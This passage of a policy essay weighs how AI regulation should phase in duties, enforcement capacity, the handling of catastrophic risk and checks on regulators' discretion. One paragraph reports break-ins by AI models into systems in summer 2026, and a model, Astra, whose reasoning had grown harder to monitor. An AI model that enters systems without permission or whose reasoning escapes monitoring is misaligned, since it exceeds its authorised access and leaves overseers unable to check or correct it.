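Oversight also has to expand to new groups of companies as planned. Setting a fixed date in law for each group would help, since a company would then have to persuade lawmakers to change the law to avoid its turn.

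If duties start only when the regulator has the capacity to enforce them, the law avoids creating hundreds of violations that nobody will pursue. The Commission's 2025 proposal, which Christoph describes, came close to this design by tying the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards. Staffing would be a riskier condition than standards, because a government that dislikes the law could postpone the duties forever by refusing to fund the posts. The law therefore needs to set a latest start date.

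Capacity is also difficult to define in a statute. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) compared the AI policies of eight governments and stressed that a documented commitment doesn't prove that anyone can carry it out. A country could meet a target of 60 staff by transferring 60 people who have never tested a model. A better condition would be a demonstration, such as ten trial reviews that independent experts judged competent.

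All four designs treat a law as a single block, but its duties can start at different times. A duty to register costs companies little and lets the regulator see which ones the law covers. The EU has a similar rule for the most advanced models, whose providers must tell the Commission about them, even during development. If New York had required every employer with a covered tool to register, officials could have checked whether a registered employer with no audit had broken the rule or wasn't subject to it. On the present evidence, a sensible sequence would start with registration and incident reports for everyone and deep reviews for the riskiest developers. Demanding duties could then extend to other companies on fixed dates.

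### Duties that nobody enforces yet

This sequence would leave many companies with duties that officials rarely check. Supporters of early duties think such duties change behaviour anyway, and some evidence supports this. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, employees who worked on responsible AI reported that their company gave other development work priority. Several studies found that these employees used existing or expected laws to win staff and money. A manager who has refused a request for more testing on ethical grounds may agree once lawyers get involved.

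The EU's one-year grace period for general-purpose models is a more direct example. The European Commission, which is assessing its own policy, says most of the relevant providers signed the code of practice that year and have been carrying it out. It also says the AI Office discussed with them how to improve their assessment of systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found the Office's approach "very cooperative".

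*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a less flattering account from an official in March, more than halfway through that year. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data that the law already required. This fits the view that unenforced duties teach companies to ignore the law. The largest companies had the most lawyers and could best afford to comply, so ignorance and cost are poor explanations for their reluctance.

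Companies may also respond with what Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", creating committees and documents that change no decisions. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this pattern among American employers after they became subject to anti-discrimination law. Courts often accepted the new personnel procedures as evidence of fairness, even where employers had changed little else. A regulator that checks only documents would make the same mistake.

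These findings are easier to reconcile if companies respond mainly to the enforcement they expect. Providers knew that the Commission could fine them from August 2026, which gave them a reason to sign the code and talk to the Office. But until then, withholding a document had few consequences for them. If so, an unenforced duty can be useful preparation for a year or two but becomes harmful if no enforcement date follows. Japan may eventually provide a harder test of this explanation because its 2025 AI law, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies.

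Early duties probably have the least effect on start-ups. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large technology companies to support this kind of work because they have to put survival first. The threat of a future law is also most persuasive in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

### Severe and irreversible harm

Delaying enforcement until the state has more capacity is easiest to defend where a later remedy can repair most of the damage. If a shop fails to put up a notice about its cameras, officials can make it put one up next year. Delay is harder to defend for rules meant to prevent a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or the release of a dangerous biological agent, because a later fine can't undo the harm.

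Whether early oversight is worth its cost may depend largely on the probability of a serious accident. As a rough illustration, if the most capable models carry a 1% chance each year of an accident costing €10 billion, the expected loss is €100 million a year. Twenty more caseworkers would cost €3 million a year, and safety duties might cost ten developers €2 million each, for a total of €23 million. Oversight would then pay for itself if it prevented just under a quarter of the expected loss. If the chance of an accident were 0.1%, even perfect oversight would cost more than it saved on these figures. Nobody knows the true probability, and people who disagree about early regulation often disagree mainly about this number.

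None of the break-ins by AI models in summer 2026 was a catastrophe, but they make the higher estimates harder to dismiss. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended. OpenAI added that it would not accept any further loss of its ability to monitor that reasoning. A regulator whose powers began only once it was fully staffed could not have demanded the evidence behind the decision to release Astra.

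Introducing oversight quickly could increase risk. An inexperienced regulator might approve inadequate tests, and the company could then cite the approval to reassure customers and courts. Officials can limit this danger by requesting evidence and ordering companies to fix obvious problems, without certifying that any model is safe.

Uncertainty is also a reason to start early with a small group. If duties on ten developers turn out to be unnecessary, lawmakers can repeal them after losing perhaps €23 million a year, but they can't reverse a catastrophe that the duties might have prevented. This argument doesn't apply to every AI rule, since a poor film recommendation can't do comparable harm. It supports exempting the most dangerous models from any capacity condition and reviewing them whenever a major new version appears, because a review every two years would miss several generations of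 models. The regulator should also reserve a few of its ten reviews for emergencies, including ones caused by companies it didn't expect.

### Safeguards on officials' discretion

Under all of these designs, officials still decide which companies to pursue. Publishing their criteria is the safeguard that requires the fewest resources, and it helps most when the criteria are specific enough for outsiders to notice departures. A promise to focus on "serious risks" is hard to check because it excludes almost nothing. A rule that officials will open a case whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission is much easier to check, but it would also make them open cases over trivial incidents. Officials should therefore be able to depart from the criteria if they record why.

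Written reasons for not acting matter most after officials have found evidence of a violation. EU competition law offers a model. In *Automec* (1992), an EU court ruled that the Commission may set priorities among complaints but must give reasons for rejecting one, and judges can review those reasons. Complainants have far less recourse in the United States, where courts since *Heckler v. Chaney* generally presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. If an AI regulator received 500 complaints a year and spent a day on each reply, the replies would take more than two staff-years, which is more than a deep review takes. The regulator could send standard replies to weak complaints and keep full explanations for cases it opened and then dropped.

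The companies officials pursue already receive more attention than those they spare. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes draft rules with "tightly structured defence rights" for model providers. These rights are valuable protection against an official who wants to punish a critic, but they don't protect the public from one who wants to spare a friend, because that case never reaches the stage where anyone needs a defence.

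Expiry dates are weaker than they look, as President Trump's repeated extensions for TikTok showed. They work better when they are hard to extend. A law could let a regulator suspend a duty once for six months and require a legislative vote for anything longer. Legislators might still approve a longer suspension, but they would have to vote for it in public.

Outside review has the best evidence behind it, since New York's state auditors found many potential violations that the city's consumer department had missed. This took access to the department's files and the skill to repeat its work. Reviewers of an AI regulator would need both, and would compete with the regulator for scarce specialists. They could save effort by rechecking only a small random sample of closed cases. The New York auditors couldn't force the department to investigate further, so a reviewer's findings should also go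 to a body that can, such as a legislature that controls the regulator's budget.

Regular reports of closed cases would let outsiders see where enforcement stops. For each type of case, a report could give the number officials opened, the step at which each one ended and why. With only about 30 model providers, readers might guess which company a case concerned even without a name, so officials may have to delay some details until an investigation is over. A bigger danger is that politicians judge the regulator by the total number of closed cases. An agency that completes 200 document checks would look 20 times as productive as one that completes ten deep reviews, even if the checks found no inadequate tests. The reports should therefore count checks and reviews separately and include the results of random audits, which are harder for officials to improve by choosing easy cases.
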